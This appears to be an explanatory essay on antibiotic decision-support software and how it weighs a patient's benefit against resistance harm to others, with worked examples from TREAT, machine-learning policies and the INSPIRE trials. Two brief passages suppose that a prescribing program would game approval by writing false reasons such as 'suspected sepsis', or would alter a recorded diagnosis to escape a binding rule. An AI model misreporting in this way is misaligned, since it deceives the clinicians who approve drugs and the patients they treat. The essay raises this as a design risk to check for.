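Holmes and Hughes recommend threshold analysis instead of choosing one price. An analyst works out how high the price would have to be to change the decision, then asks whether the true price is likely to be higher or lower. In the running case the threshold is $37, or about $30 after including the woman's own later risk. The threshold doesn't settle the choice, but a committee can judge whether the harm exceeds $30 more easily than it can agree on an exact figure.

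Ayinde, Ross and Jackson (2023), in *Economic evaluation of antimicrobial resistance in curable sexually transmitted infections*, calculated how high the cost of resistance would have to be to cancel one gonorrhoea drug's cost advantage over another. In a trial with 720 patients, ceftriaxone cured 98% of infections and gentamicin, an older drug, cured 91%. Ceftriaxone was cheaper for the health service overall because fewer patients needed further treatment, but it is also one of the few drugs that still reliably cure gonorrhoea. Its cost advantage disappeared once harm from resistance added £3.84 to the cost of a dose, raising it from £4.60 to £8.44.

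Shrestha and colleagues' estimates for this type of drug range from $1.0 to $25.6, so the threshold falls inside the range, as it does for the bladder infection. Ayinde and colleagues counted only costs to the health service in that comparison. The threshold would be higher if they had included the extra illness among patients whose treatment failed and among people those patients might infect in the meantime.

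In other decisions the price hardly matters. *Cost-effectiveness of point-of-care C-Reactive Protein test compared to current clinical practice* evaluates a blood test that helps doctors in Afghanistan decide which patients with fever need antibiotics. Including the Thai price of resistance lowered the cost per additional correctly treated patient only from $11.22 to $9.60. The results of *Cost-effectiveness analysis of procalcitonin and lung ultrasonography guided antibiotic prescriptions*, a Swiss evaluation of tests for chest infections, also did not depend heavily on the price.

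The price matters even less in sepsis. If survival would give the patient ten QALYs, even the one-point gain in survival considered earlier is worth $10,000 to her, about 75 times the highest price in the table of estimates. At the other extreme, any price above zero rules out an antibiotic that does the patient no good. In either case, a system with an integrated objective would give the same advice whichever published price its developers chose. Their choice matters for patients like the woman with the bladder infection, who gain only a little from the broad drug.

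## Systems that weigh patient and public in one objective

Since the 2000s, developers of antibiotic software have put a number on the harm that broad-spectrum antibiotics do to other people, though they have rarely measured it. One team assigned the harm a cost in dollars, another applied a penalty to every broad-spectrum drug, and a third used the preferences of 49 clinicians. All three combined this harm with the benefit to the patient in a single objective.

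### The curve of best trade-offs

The effect of a weight that determines each patient's treatment is easier to see across a whole clinic. Suppose again that the narrow drug has a 95% chance of working in 70 of 100 women and a 45% chance in the other 30, while the broad drug has a 95% chance in everyone. Switching a woman from the narrow drug to the broad one prevents half a failure on average if she is one of the 30, and none if she is one of the 70.

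| Policy | Broad courses | Failed treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow drug for everyone | 0 | 20 |
| Broad drug for 15 of the 30 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Broad drug for all 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Broad drug for 30 women chosen at random | 30 | 15.5 |
| Broad drug for everyone | 100 | 5 |

The top three policies lie on the Pareto frontier, the curve of best attainable trade-offs, where a clinic can't prevent more failures without using more broad drugs. The bottom two policies are off the curve, so a clinic following either of them could improve without anyone deciding how much weight to give harm to others. Once the clinic is on the curve, someone has to choose that weight, λ. The clinic should then give the 30 women the broad drug if 0.5 × *L* > λ × *H*, where *L* is the loss from a failed first drug and *H* is the extra harm to others from a broad course.

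### TREAT and its charge for resistance

The approach behind TREAT, a decision-support program for hospitals, goes back to the 1990s. Leibovici, Shraga and Andreassen (1999), in *How do you choose antibiotic treatment?*, took the case of a patient with a severe urinary infection and argued that doctors should compare the benefits and detriments of each drug. TREAT does this with a network of linked probabilities that connects symptoms, bacteria and antibiotics. From a patient's data it estimates which drugs are likely to work, and then it scores each one roughly as

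score = survival benefit − cost of the drug − side effects − charge for future resistance

Paul and Eliakim Raz write in *Choosing wisely antibiotic treatment to reduce futile therapy* that the charge rises with the range of bacteria the drug acts on. In their data it averaged $920 for the drugs doctors prescribed and $346 for the drugs TREAT recommended. Both figures are well above the published prices for one course, which were at most $132.

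Even so, for a septic patient who would gain ten healthy years by surviving, a $900 charge offsets an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points in the chance of survival.

The main test of TREAT was a trial with 2,326 patients that randomly assigned whole wards to use the program or not. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that 73% of patients on the TREAT wards received appropriate empirical treatment, compared with 64% on the others. Treatment counts as appropriate if it works against the bacteria the laboratory later finds. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.48, with an uncertainty range from 0.95 to 2.29, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that TREAT made no difference. A trial of wards contains less independent evidence than its number of patients suggests, because patients on the same ward share doctors and often bacteria.

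Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013), in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*, add that the TREAT wards had shorter hospital stays and used fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics. The trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths within a month. The total charge for resistance was also lower on the TREAT wards, but this is weak evidence of a benefit to other people, because it shows only that doctors chose drugs with a lower charge. Nobody counted resistant infections in other people.

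A system that penalizes antibiotic resistance can still recommend more treatment where doctors give too little, because its objective also includes the patient's benefit. At Hvidovre Hospital in Copenhagen, where resistance was rare, researchers compared TREAT's advice with what doctors had prescribed for 161 patients. TREAT's choices would have covered the bacteria in 86% of documented infections, compared with 66% for the doctors' choices. But TREAT would have used more antibiotics overall, and the penalty for future resistance did not differ significantly between the two.

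Paul and Eliakim Raz then changed the value TREAT assigns to the patient's survival. Using the records of 11,884 elderly patients, they built a score that predicts death within 30 days from causes other than infection. If a patient was likely to die soon of another cause, the program assigned a lower benefit to an antibiotic that might save her from the infection. With the change, TREAT restricted treatment for 46 of 463 patients (9.9%), and the average charge fell from $346 to $284.

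For these patients, a $900 charge now cancels nearly 11 percentage points of extra survival, because a month of life is worth at most about $8,300 at $100,000 per QALY. If the system counts only survival as a benefit, it could also deny an antibiotic to the dying woman who needs one for pain.

Health workers surveyed in the same research said that antibiotics at the end of life should be reserved in the way invasive treatments are, but doctors had prescribed them to 89% of the patients who died within 30 days. Infectious disease experts were more conservative than the modified program. Paul and Eliakim Raz recommend using TREAT but call for a public debate about antibiotics at the end of life.

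### The weight implied by a threshold

Many prediction tools have no stated weight for benefit to the patient against harm to the public. They recommend the broader-spectrum drug when the predicted chance of resistance passes some threshold, so the choice of threshold implicitly determines that weight.

*Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing* gives an example from a children's hospital in Cambodia, where the usual drug is ceftriaxone and the alternative is typically a carbapenem. With a threshold of 21%, all 15 children in the test data whose infections were resistant to ceftriaxone would get the alternative, but so would 14 of the 33 whose infections ceftriaxone could treat. The paper describes the harm from future resistance as hard to quantify and suggests choosing a threshold by clinical judgement, then working backwards to the value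 that this choice implies.

The calculation is short if the carbapenem always works and the drugs differ in no other way. At the threshold, the child's expected gain equals the weighted harm to others, so

0.21 × *L* = λ × *H*

A 21% threshold therefore treats the extra harm from one carbapenem course as about a fifth of the harm to a child whose first drug fails. Clinicians who think this gives the harm from the carbapenem course too much weight when the child could die should lower the threshold.

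*Prediction of ciprofloxacin resistance in hospitalized patients using machine learning* uses a related formula. At a threshold *p*, the harm of avoiding a drug that would have worked is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the benefit of avoiding one that would have failed. At a threshold of 21%, this ratio is 0.27.

### A separate policy for each weight

In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) varied the relative weight of patient and public in the objective. They used 15,806 urine samples from women with simple urinary infections at two Boston hospitals. The laboratory had tested each sample against two narrow-spectrum and two broad-spectrum antibiotics, so the researchers knew how the bacteria responded to all four, including those the doctor hadn't prescribed.

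Let *Y* be 1 if a drug works against the bacteria and 0 if not, and let *C* be 1 if the drug is broad and 0 if it is narrow. The reward for choosing a drug is

reward = ω × *Y* + (1 − ω) × (1 − *C*)

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight on effectiveness. In the running case, the narrow drug has an average reward of 0.80 × ω + (1 − ω), and the broad one 0.95 × ω. The broad drug wins when ω is above about 0.87. At an ω of 0.92, a broad drug needs an advantage of about 9 percentage points, and at 0.80 it needs 25.

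Boominathan and colleagues compared three ways to find the best policy for a given trade-off. One predicts each drug's chance of working and sets a threshold for each drug. It chooses a narrow drug if one passes, and falls back on a narrow drug if none does. The researchers searched many combinations of thresholds for the one with the fewest mismatches at each level of broad-drug use. Thresholds are easy to explain but waste information, because a drug that barely passes counts the same as one almost certain to work. Another method avoids this by putting the predicted chances into the reward formula and choosing the drug with the highest result.

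Direct learning skips the predictions. A single model gives each drug a score based on the patient's history and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Training then minimises

−(sum over all drugs of reward × log(share))

This moves the shares towards the drugs with the highest rewards. The model only has to learn which drug is best for a patient, and this can be simpler than learning how likely each drug is to work.

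The researchers trained the policies on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016.

| Policy | Bacteria resisted the drug | Broad drugs used |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Thresholds, fewer mismatches | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| Direct learning, fewer mismatches | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Thresholds, fewest broad drugs | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Direct learning, fewest broad drugs | 10.7% | 0.9% |

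The methods did about equally well on these patients. Direct learning was clearly better only on artificial data, which the researchers designed so that each drug's chance of working followed a complicated rule but the best choice followed a simple one. A hospital could therefore use thresholds for simple urinary infections and lose little.

All of these policies beat the doctors on both measures, so the doctors could have improved on both at once. Patient and public interests still conflict in the choice between the two direct-learning policies. Per 100 women, the one that prescribes fewer broad drugs avoids about 30 broad courses but causes 1.8 more mismatches than the other, or one more for every 16 broad courses avoided. If each broad course does $17.4 of harm to others, 16 courses would do about $280 of harm, slightly more than the $247 loss assumed for one failed drug. At $8 a course,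 they would do only about $130.

Boominathan and colleagues also tested an earlier method that chose the drug with the lowest predicted resistance. It had very few mismatches but chose broad drugs almost every time. A patient-only objective would lead to the same choices for these women if it counted only the current infection.

Direct learning can also leave some decisions to the doctor. The researchers added "defer" as an extra option, which earned the reward of the doctor's own choice plus a small bonus. As the bonus grew, the model deferred more often and kept the cases where doctors did worst. Its mismatch rate on the cases it kept was 2.0 points lower than the doctors' when it deferred 45% of cases, and 3.1 points lower when it deferred 85%.

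The objective's weakness is that the penalty (1 − ω) is the same for every broad course, regardless of how common resistance already is or how easily the patient could pass bacteria to others. The researchers offer a set of policies with different weights and let the user choose among them.

### Weights from clinicians' rankings

Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, got their weights from clinicians. In 2024, 49 British prescribers ranked 13 fictional antibiotics by how suitable they were for a urinary infection. Each drug had a short profile that included its toxicity, its risk of causing *C. difficile* infection, its WHO group and whether it was available as a tablet or by drip. Because the drugs were fictional, the prescribers had to judge the profiles rather than rely on habits with familiar names. The task took about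 nine minutes on average.

A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a drug's ranking. Being specific to urinary infections raised it most, and toxicity lowered it most.

The algorithm combines these weights with 15 prediction models, trained on records from a Boston hospital. Thirteen predict whether the patient's bacteria will respond to a particular antibiotic, and the other two predict *C. difficile* infection and toxicity. Accuracy varies a lot among the 15 models. The *C. difficile* model ranked two patients correctly by risk 88% of the time, but the ampicillin model did so only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

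The value of a drug for a patient is

value = *p* × (outcomes + characteristics + severity bonus)

where *p* is the chance that the drug works against her bacteria. The outcomes part gives credit for a low risk of toxicity and *C. difficile*. The characteristics part covers cost, tablets, specificity to urinary infections and the WHO group. The bonus goes to drugs available by drip, and it grows exponentially with an illness score from 0 to 3. It is about 20 times as large for the sickest patients as for the mildest cases.

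To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that the other credits add up to 5 for a narrow drug and 3 for a broad one, that both drugs are available by drip, and that the bonus starts at 1.

| Patient | Narrow drug, 80% chance | Broad drug, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest illness | 0.80 × (5 + 1) = 4.8 | 0.95 × (3 + 1) = 3.8 |
| Most severe illness | 0.80 × (5 + 20) = 20.0 | 0.95 × (3 + 20) = 21.9 |

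The narrow drug gets the same extra credit in both rows, but that credit matters much less next to the large bonus, so the chance of working determines the result. This mostly prevents the algorithm from sparing antibiotics in ways that harm septic patients.

The formula multiplies the credit for an Access drug, one of WHO's first choices, by the chance that the drug works. But a broad-spectrum drug promotes resistance whether or not it cures the patient, so a separate penalty would better represent the harm to others.

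Howard and colleagues tested the algorithm on the records of 336 emergency patients whose urine had grown bacteria. It chose an Access drug that worked against the bacteria in 75.6% of cases, while the doctors did so in 11.9%. The gap comes almost entirely from the type of drug chosen, since the algorithm's choice worked in 83.6% of cases and the doctors' in 79.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The algorithm also chose effective drugs available as tablets more often (69.0% against 22.6%), which could let more patients avoid a drip.

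The comparison favors the algorithm. Its objective rewards choosing Access drugs, and the test measures how often it chooses them. The algorithm also assumes that the patient needs treatment for a urinary infection, which the doctors had to work out. A third of the patients had no recorded symptoms suggesting one, and 48% had no recorded diagnosis of one. Some doctors may have chosen a broad drug because they suspected pneumonia or a bloodstream infection. The main findings held when Howard and colleagues repeated the test on 112 patients with a recorded urinary infection and known allergy history, so this explanation is less likely to account for the whole gap.

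The weight on the WHO group is the only part of the objective that mainly concerns other people, and it reflects clinicians' preferences rather than measured harm. Clinicians may rank Access drugs highly because they worry about resistance, because guidelines favour these drugs, or because they consider them safer for the patient. The rankings don't show which of these reasons applied, so nobody can convert the weight into a number of resistant infections prevented.

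The weights also differed between specialties. Nitrofurantoin had the highest typical value under most groups' weights, but gentamicin ranked first under those of surgeons and intensive care doctors. Howard and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, because each hospital could run the ranking exercise with its own staff. Local weights make sense for choosing between tablets and drips, but less so for harm to strangers, which doesn't depend on the prescriber's specialty.

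A simulation on old records also can't show whether doctors would follow the advice, whether resistance would fall, or whether patients would recover. Nitrofurantoin may work against the bacteria in a laboratory and still be the wrong choice for a kidney infection, and the main test didn't distinguish between bladder and kidney infections. Because the algorithm always recommends an antibiotic, it can't prevent prescriptions for patients who don't need one.

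### Learning from simulated resistance

The penalty in Boominathan and colleagues' objective and the Access credit in Howard and colleagues' stay the same however much resistance grows. Lee and Blumberg (2026), in *abx_amr_simulator*, describe software that lets prescribing change resistance. A program can practise on a simulated community and learn by reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = (1 − λ) × individual + λ × community

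The individual part is the average clinical benefit to the patients treated, and the community part is higher when resistance is lower. Unlike the λ in the running case, this one gives the two parts equal weight at 0.5 and the individual part no weight at 1. At 1, the program would do best by never prescribing, because the community part measures resistance but not untreated illness.

The simulator models resistance to each drug as a leaky balloon. Every course adds pressure, and some leaks out over time. An S-shaped curve then converts the pressure into the chance that a new infection resists the drug. One more course raises that chance most in the steep middle of the curve and very little near either end. The marginal harm of a course therefore changes as people use the drug, which a fixed penalty per course can't capture. Users can also set up the simulator so that using one drug raises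 resistance to another.

The simulator models resistance as a leaky balloon, so resistance always falls when prescribing stops. Resistance may not always fall in reality, and Lee and Blumberg plan to add irreversible changes. The simulator also generates a fixed number of patients at each step, so curing one patient doesn't reduce the number who fall ill later.

Even when λ is 0, a program that plans far enough ahead will limit antibiotic use to protect its own future patients. The community term therefore counts some harm twice unless it covers only people the program never treats.

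Learning a good policy is difficult because the program may have only partial information. It gets an estimate of each patient's chance of infection but is never told whether she was infected. Its figures for local resistance can be noisy, biased or out of date, like the tables hospitals publish once a year. If resistance rises, the program has to work out which of its many earlier prescriptions contributed, and by how much.

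Noise alone can hide the effect for years. Suppose a laboratory tests 700 samples a year and finds that 20% are resistant, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If more careful prescribing lowered resistance by half a point a year, the change would take six years to equal that margin. A program that learned only from these reports would detect the harm from withholding a drug within days and the benefit much later, if at all. In a simulator, the developer can remove the noise and delay one at a time to see how much each affects the policy.

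Lee and Blumberg describe the software and how to use it, but report no results from trained policies. Their paper therefore doesn't show which value of λ works best, or whether a policy learned in the simulator would be safe to use in a hospital.

### TREAT in daily use

Doctors at Beilinson Hospital in Israel began using TREAT in routine care in 2015, and those at Rambam Hospital in 2017. In *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions*, Leibovici, Paul and colleagues compared patients before and after the change (1,735 and 5,930 at Beilinson). The share of documented infections that received appropriate treatment rose by 24% to 51%, and the death rate fell by 12%. Doctors also used fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics and more narrow-spectrum ones.

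But doctors used TREAT less and less, until they had almost stopped using it and the project ended. They must have treated many of the later patients without it, so it is hard to credit the program with the improvement. Other changes in the hospitals could also have contributed.

Leibovici and colleagues still think such a system is justified. They want it built into the patient's electronic record, so that doctors enter data and prescribe in one place. They also want it to respond almost instantly and advise on doses. They don't mention any objection from doctors to the charge for resistance.

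## Patient-only systems under limits set by an institution

TREAT and the other systems described so far include harm to others in the objective. Under an institutional limit, the objective is patient-only and the hospital restricts which drugs the system can choose, so the system needs no value for λ or *H*. For the woman with the bladder infection, the hospital might allow only the narrow drug unless she has a fever, is allergic to it or recently had an infection resistant to it.

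### From limits on doctors to limits on programs

Some limits that hospitals place on human prescribers would work differently on a program. For example, doctors may depart from a guideline on which drug to use first when they see a reason. If developers give a patient-only system the guideline as one more input, it will still recommend the broad drug whenever that drug is better for the patient. If they instead use the guideline to remove drugs before the system ranks the rest, the limit holds, but someone has to write down every exception in advance.

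Doctors may accept a limit more readily if their own hospital has agreed on it. *Antimicrobial ethicists* (Yen and Cutrell, 2021) describes "expected practices", which a hospital's leaders and clinicians agree on together using local data. When one hospital made shorter antibiotic courses an expected practice, doctors who had worried about their autonomy under other limits did not object, and courses became shorter. This kind of agreement could affect whether doctors follow a program's advice, though it would make no difference to the program itself.

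Hospitals require approval for some drugs. The doctor explains why the patient needs the drug, and a specialist or pharmacist approves or refuses the request. Yen and Cutrell point out that this can lead doctors to withhold information or record a false reason. A program could learn to do the same. If developers reward it for its patients' recovery and let it write the requests, training will favour whatever wording wins approval, such as "suspected sepsis", whether or not it is accurate. The approver should therefore read the patient's record instead of relying on the program's summary.

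In review after use, a pharmacist or specialist looks at prescriptions a day or two later and suggests changes. A doctor may remember the advice when she sees her next patient, but a program learns from it only if its developers retrain it on the reviewers' verdicts. Reviewers mark some prescriptions down for the harm they do to others, so a program trained on those verdicts no longer has a patient-only objective. A hospital that wants to keep the objective patient-only should instead use the reviews to correct the menu of treatments the program can choose from.

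Laboratories can also influence doctors through what they report. A laboratory may test a urine sample against ten drugs but show the results for the broad ones only if the narrow ones fail. A program connected to the laboratory's database might receive all ten results, or predict the missing ones from the patient's history. The hospital would then have to remove the broad drugs from the menu as well as from the report. Selective reports also arrive too late to affect the first prescription in the running case.

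A cap limits the number of broad courses, for example to 30 for every 100 women. If the broad drug is even slightly better for everyone, a patient-only system will recommend it for each woman in turn until it reaches the cap. In the clinic described earlier, this is no better than choosing 30 women at random, and it leads to about three times as many failed treatments as giving the drug to the 30 who need it. A cap therefore needs a rule about who gets the drug, such as requiring a minimum advantage of 10 percentage points.

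### The INSPIRE trials

The strongest evidence comes from INSPIRE, a set of four randomised trials in American hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare. The trials tested a mild limit, a prompt that doctors could override. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 29 hospitals to use the prompts and 30 to continue routine stewardship.

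At the hospitals with prompts, a computer checked each order for a broad-spectrum antibiotic to treat pneumonia in patients outside intensive care during the first three days of their stay. If the patient's estimated risk of an infection that needed the drug was below 10%, a prompt recommended a narrower one. The doctor could switch to ceftriaxone with one click or keep the original order. Decision trees built on the records of 199,903 earlier patients estimated the risk from more than 50 factors, such as past infections, recent antibiotics and how common resistant bacteria were at that hospital. Doctors at these hospitals also received training and feedback on their prescribing.

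Broad-spectrum use in the first three days fell from 614 to 429 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days at the hospitals with prompts, and from 633 to 615 at the others. (A patient on two broad-spectrum drugs for one day counts as two days of treatment.) Compared with the other hospitals, the prompts and training reduced use by 28%, with a margin of error from 22% to 34%.

The other three trials used the same approach. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues) covers 127,403 patients at the same 59 hospitals. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2025) covers 198,480 patients at 92 hospitals, which also took part in a trial on skin infections. *Targeted alerts may help doctors choose the right antibiotics* (Shryock, 2025) reports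 the result of that trial.

| Infection | Hospitals | Period with prompts | Fall in broad-spectrum days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 59 | April 2019 to June 2020 | 28% |
| Urinary | 59 | April 2019 to June 2020 | 17% |
| Abdominal | 92 | 2023 | 35% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 92 | 2023 | 28% |

The prompts do not appear to have harmed the pneumonia patients. At hospitals with prompts, 6.7% moved to intensive care, compared with 6.9% at hospitals without them. Among patients who started on a narrower drug, 10.8% later needed a broader one, compared with 11.9%. The average stay was 7.1 days with prompts and 6.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The urinary trial also found no significant difference in length of stay or time to intensive care.

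The abdominal trial is less reassuring. Length of stay was no worse with prompts, but the estimated rate of transfer to intensive care was 10% higher, with a margin of error from 1% lower to 23% higher. Gohil and colleagues call this result indeterminate. They also conclude that the prompts did not increase transfers, but the data can't rule out a modest increase.

All these results exclude patients who moved to intensive care within two days of admission, so they provide little evidence about the sickest patients. The exclusion could also hide early harm from the narrower drug, although the pneumonia results barely changed when the researchers added back patients who moved on the second day. The trials measured antibiotic use and the patients' own safety, so nobody knows how many resistant infections the prompts prevented in other people.

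Cancer patients are a harder test, because many have weak immune systems and doctors are especially reluctant to give them narrower antibiotics. Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, analysed 36,861 cancer patients from the four trials. Days on broad-spectrum antibiotics fell by 17% to 27% with the prompts, while deaths in hospital, readmissions and transfers to intensive care were similar with and without them. Between 2% and 6% of the patients had almost none of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, too few to show whether the prompts were safe for this group.

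### Why a program would respond differently from a doctor

Most doctors who saw a prompt in the pneumonia trial ignored it. Of the 4,718 patients involved, only 591 (12.5%) switched to the narrower drug as a result. Most of the fall in broad-spectrum use came from doctors' first choices. At hospitals with prompts, doctors initially chose a broad drug for 26.1% of patients, compared with 35.5% elsewhere. That difference is about 2,100 patients, more than three times the number who switched after a prompt.

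Gohil and colleagues suggest that the prompts helped doctors see how rare resistant infections were. The computer classed more than 96% of pneumonia patients as low-risk, and laboratory cultures found resistant bacteria in fewer than 2% of those patients. Doctors who had overestimated the danger could therefore prescribe fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics even if they cared no more about the public than before.

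This would not work on a patient-only system that already had accurate risk estimates. If 2% of patients need the broad drug and its side effects are mild enough, the drug is still the better choice for each patient. A system free to override the prompt would therefore do so every time. A hospital would have to make the 10% rule binding on the system and let only the doctor override it.

Doctors could also have avoided the prompt by recording a different infection, but there is little sign that they did. Pneumonia was the recorded reason for treatment in 80.0% of pneumonia patients at hospitals with prompts and 80.4% at hospitals without them. A binding rule would give a program a stronger incentive to change the diagnosis, so its developers should run the same check.

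### How a committee chooses a limit

An expert panel recommended the 10% threshold in the INSPIRE trials, and Gohil and colleagues think a higher one might have been safe and more effective. Guideline committees face a similar choice when resistance to a standard drug rises and they must decide whether to replace it for everyone. Lambregts notes in *Rational empiric antibiotic therapy in clinical practice and policy making* (2021) that no agreed percentage of resistance triggers the change. Guidelines also rarely state the ethical judgements behind their recommendations.

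Lambregts and a panel of clinicians and ethicists developed a three-stage method for committees. The committee first establishes how dangerous the infection is, what harm each drug does to the patient and how many people would have to take the broader drug for one to benefit. Then it weighs the benefits and harms for the individual patient, for all patients with the infection and for society, including future generations. Finally, it considers whether the policy is practical and records the decisive arguments, so that it can reopen the decision if one of them changes.

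One of their test cases was a Dutch hospital that treated sepsis with two standard drugs. Among bacteria of the group that includes *E. coli*, 8.8% of those in blood samples resisted the combination. The committee had to decide whether every patient with suspected sepsis should start on a carbapenem instead. Only 6.7% of these patients had such bacteria in their blood, so the number who would have to take a carbapenem for one more to get a drug that works is

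1 / (0.067 × 0.088) = 170

The true number is lower, because blood samples miss some serious infections with these bacteria. Still, resistance alone can't set the limit, because the number also depends on how many patients have these bacteria. If half of them did, the same 8.8% resistance would mean treating only 23 people for one to benefit.

The committee also needs to know how much it harms patients when the first drug fails, and Lambregts reports that the evidence for sepsis conflicts. Suppose that one in ten patients whose first drug fails dies because of the failure. Giving everyone a carbapenem would then save one life for every 1,700 courses. If survival is worth ten QALYs at $100,000 each, as assumed earlier, the benefit is about $590 per patient. That is more than any of the published prices for one course but less than the average charge of $920 that TREAT applied to doctors' prescriptions.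 Even in sepsis, the choice can be close when few patients would benefit from the broader drug.

In this method, the committee also considers whether it can limit the broader drug to higher-risk patients, whom a prediction model could help identify. If the model could find a tenth of patients who accounted for half of the resistant infections, the hospital would need to treat about 34 patients in that group for one to benefit, compared with about 305 of the rest. The committee could allow carbapenems for the high-risk tenth and keep the standard drugs for everyone else.

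Lambregts's panel tried the method in two discussions whose participants included doctors, a pharmacist, a hospital manager, a patient and a healthy member of the public. The discussions tested whether the method was complete and practical, not whether it led to better decisions. The method lists what a committee should consider but not how much weight to give each consideration, so two committees with the same facts could choose different limits.

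Professional bodies can disagree, so a developer who builds "the guideline" into a menu may have to choose between guidelines. Yen and Cutrell describe how the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to support an international sepsis guideline, partly because it recommended combining drugs in case the bacteria were resistant. The society was concerned about harm to patients as well as resistance. The menu also needs regular review. Just over a decade before Yen and Cutrell wrote, many doctors considered shorter antibiotic courses dangerous and even unethical, but trials have since shown that they work as well as longer ones for most common infections.

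### A national target and one patient

In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a target that at least 70% of the antibiotics people use worldwide should come from WHO's Access group. A government can adopt the same target nationally to check whether doctors rely too heavily on Watch and Reserve drugs, but the percentage does not show which patients should get those drugs.

The clinic described earlier can give the narrow drug to 70% of its patients without harming anyone, because only 30 of its 100 women need the broad drug. Suppose a second clinic treats more resistant infections, and 50 of its 100 women need the broad drug. To meet the same 70% target, it must give 20 of those women the narrow drug, which lowers their chance of cure from 95% to 45% and causes 10 more failures. A third clinic where only 10 women need the broad drug could give it to 20 others who don't need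 it and still meet the target. A government should therefore apply the target to the country's total and let each clinic's menu depend on its patients.

The Access share can also rise without any reduction in broad-spectrum use. If a country uses 60 courses of Access drugs and 40 of others, adding 34 unnecessary Access courses brings the share to just over 70%. The INSPIRE hospitals considerably reduced their use of the broadest drugs, but switching to ceftriaxone, the narrower drug in the prompts, doesn't raise the Access share, because ceftriaxone is a Watch drug, as are most of the drugs it replaced. A system whose objective was to reach 70% could miss that improvement and recommend unnecessary Access drugs instead.

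### Refusals, exceptions and appeals

Under an approval system, someone other than the patient's doctor usually decides whether to refuse a drug. This leaves the doctor free to argue for her patient, but the person deciding may never have met the patient. Yen and Cutrell say that agreed guidelines or measures of appropriate use should govern approval and review, so that refusals aren't arbitrary. They also admit that appropriate use is hard to measure. Hospitals can easily count days of treatment, but that doesn't measure whether patients needed the drugs. If a program applies the limit, the hospital should name a person responsible for each refusal, so that patients have someone to question.

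Patients may never learn that a limit affected their treatment. The ethics board for the INSPIRE trials waived individual consent, which is easier to defend when doctors can override the prompt than when a rule binds them. Under a binding menu, the system can truthfully tell the woman that the narrow drug is the best one the clinic offers first for her infection. It should also tell her what she is giving up and why, as a system with an integrated objective should, because otherwise she can't know there is anything to appeal.

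A clinic can also tell patients about its policy before they need treatment. Yen and Cutrell describe a small trial with 14 clinicians in Los Angeles, in which half displayed a signed poster promising to prescribe antibiotics carefully. Inappropriate prescriptions for respiratory infections fell, and appropriate ones did not.

Some exceptions can be part of the menu from the start, such as allergies or a recent resistant infection. For others, the system can compare the best drug on the menu with the best drug off it, and request an exception when

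chance of cure with the best drug off the menu − chance of cure with the best drug on it > *e*

where *e* is a gap chosen by the committee. With *e* at 20 percentage points, the system would request the broad drug for the 30 women in the first clinic who gain 50 points from it. If the clinic's records couldn't distinguish those women from the others, the gap would be 15 points for everyone and nobody would qualify. The committee should set a much smaller *e* for infections that can kill, and in an emergency the patient should get the drug at once and the review should come afterwards.

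Automatic requests treat similar patients alike, but the system can only use what is in the record, so doctors and patients still need a way to appeal. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal and answer in time to help the patient, which for a painful bladder infection means the same day. In the INSPIRE trials, the hospitals recorded each patient's estimated risk when the doctor prescribed. A similar record would let the person hearing the appeal see what the system had missed. If many appeals succeed for the same reason, the committee should add that reason to the menu's exceptions.

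## One objective or outside limits: comparing the two designs

A committee that grants an exception whenever the broad drug adds more than 20 percentage points has in effect set a price on each broad course. If a failed first drug costs the woman $247, those 20 points are worth about $49 to her, so a system that charged $49 for each broad course would make the same exceptions. An institutional limit and an integrated objective can therefore lead to the same prescriptions. The two designs differ when patients' needs change, and when someone has to explain a decision or answer for it.

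### A well-placed cap and the right price

Suppose a hospital wants the largest possible total benefit for its patients but caps the total harm that their broad courses do to others. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, solved the same problem for a government choosing projects within a fixed budget. Applied to the hospital, their method divides each patient's gain from the broad drug by the harm her course does to others. The patients with the highest ratios get the drug until the hospital reaches the cap. If *k* is the ratio at which it stops, the rule for each patient is

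gain > *k* × harm

The hospital can't improve on this, because moving a course from a patient above the line to one below it would lose benefit without reducing the harm.

An integrated objective follows the same rule, with λ in place of *k*. A hospital that sets a cap therefore also chooses a weight for harm to others, even if nobody calculates it. A very tight cap can push that weight above 1, which makes harm to a stranger count for more than equal harm to the patient. Few people would defend this, so a weight above 1 suggests that the cap is too tight.

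Suppose five patients would gain 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 more units of health from the broad drug than from the narrow one, and each course of the broad drug does the same harm to others. If the hospital caps use at two courses and gives them where the gain is largest, the patients who gain 9 and 6 get the broad drug. Any penalty between 4 and 6 units per course gives the same result.

The two designs can give different results when patients' gains are tied. Suppose five patients would gain 9, 6, 6, 2 and 1 from the broad drug, and the limit is two courses. With a penalty just below 6 per course, three patients would get the drug, and with a penalty just above 6, only one would. Weinstein and Zeckhauser allow a lottery for the last place. In a large hospital, a difference of one course hardly matters.

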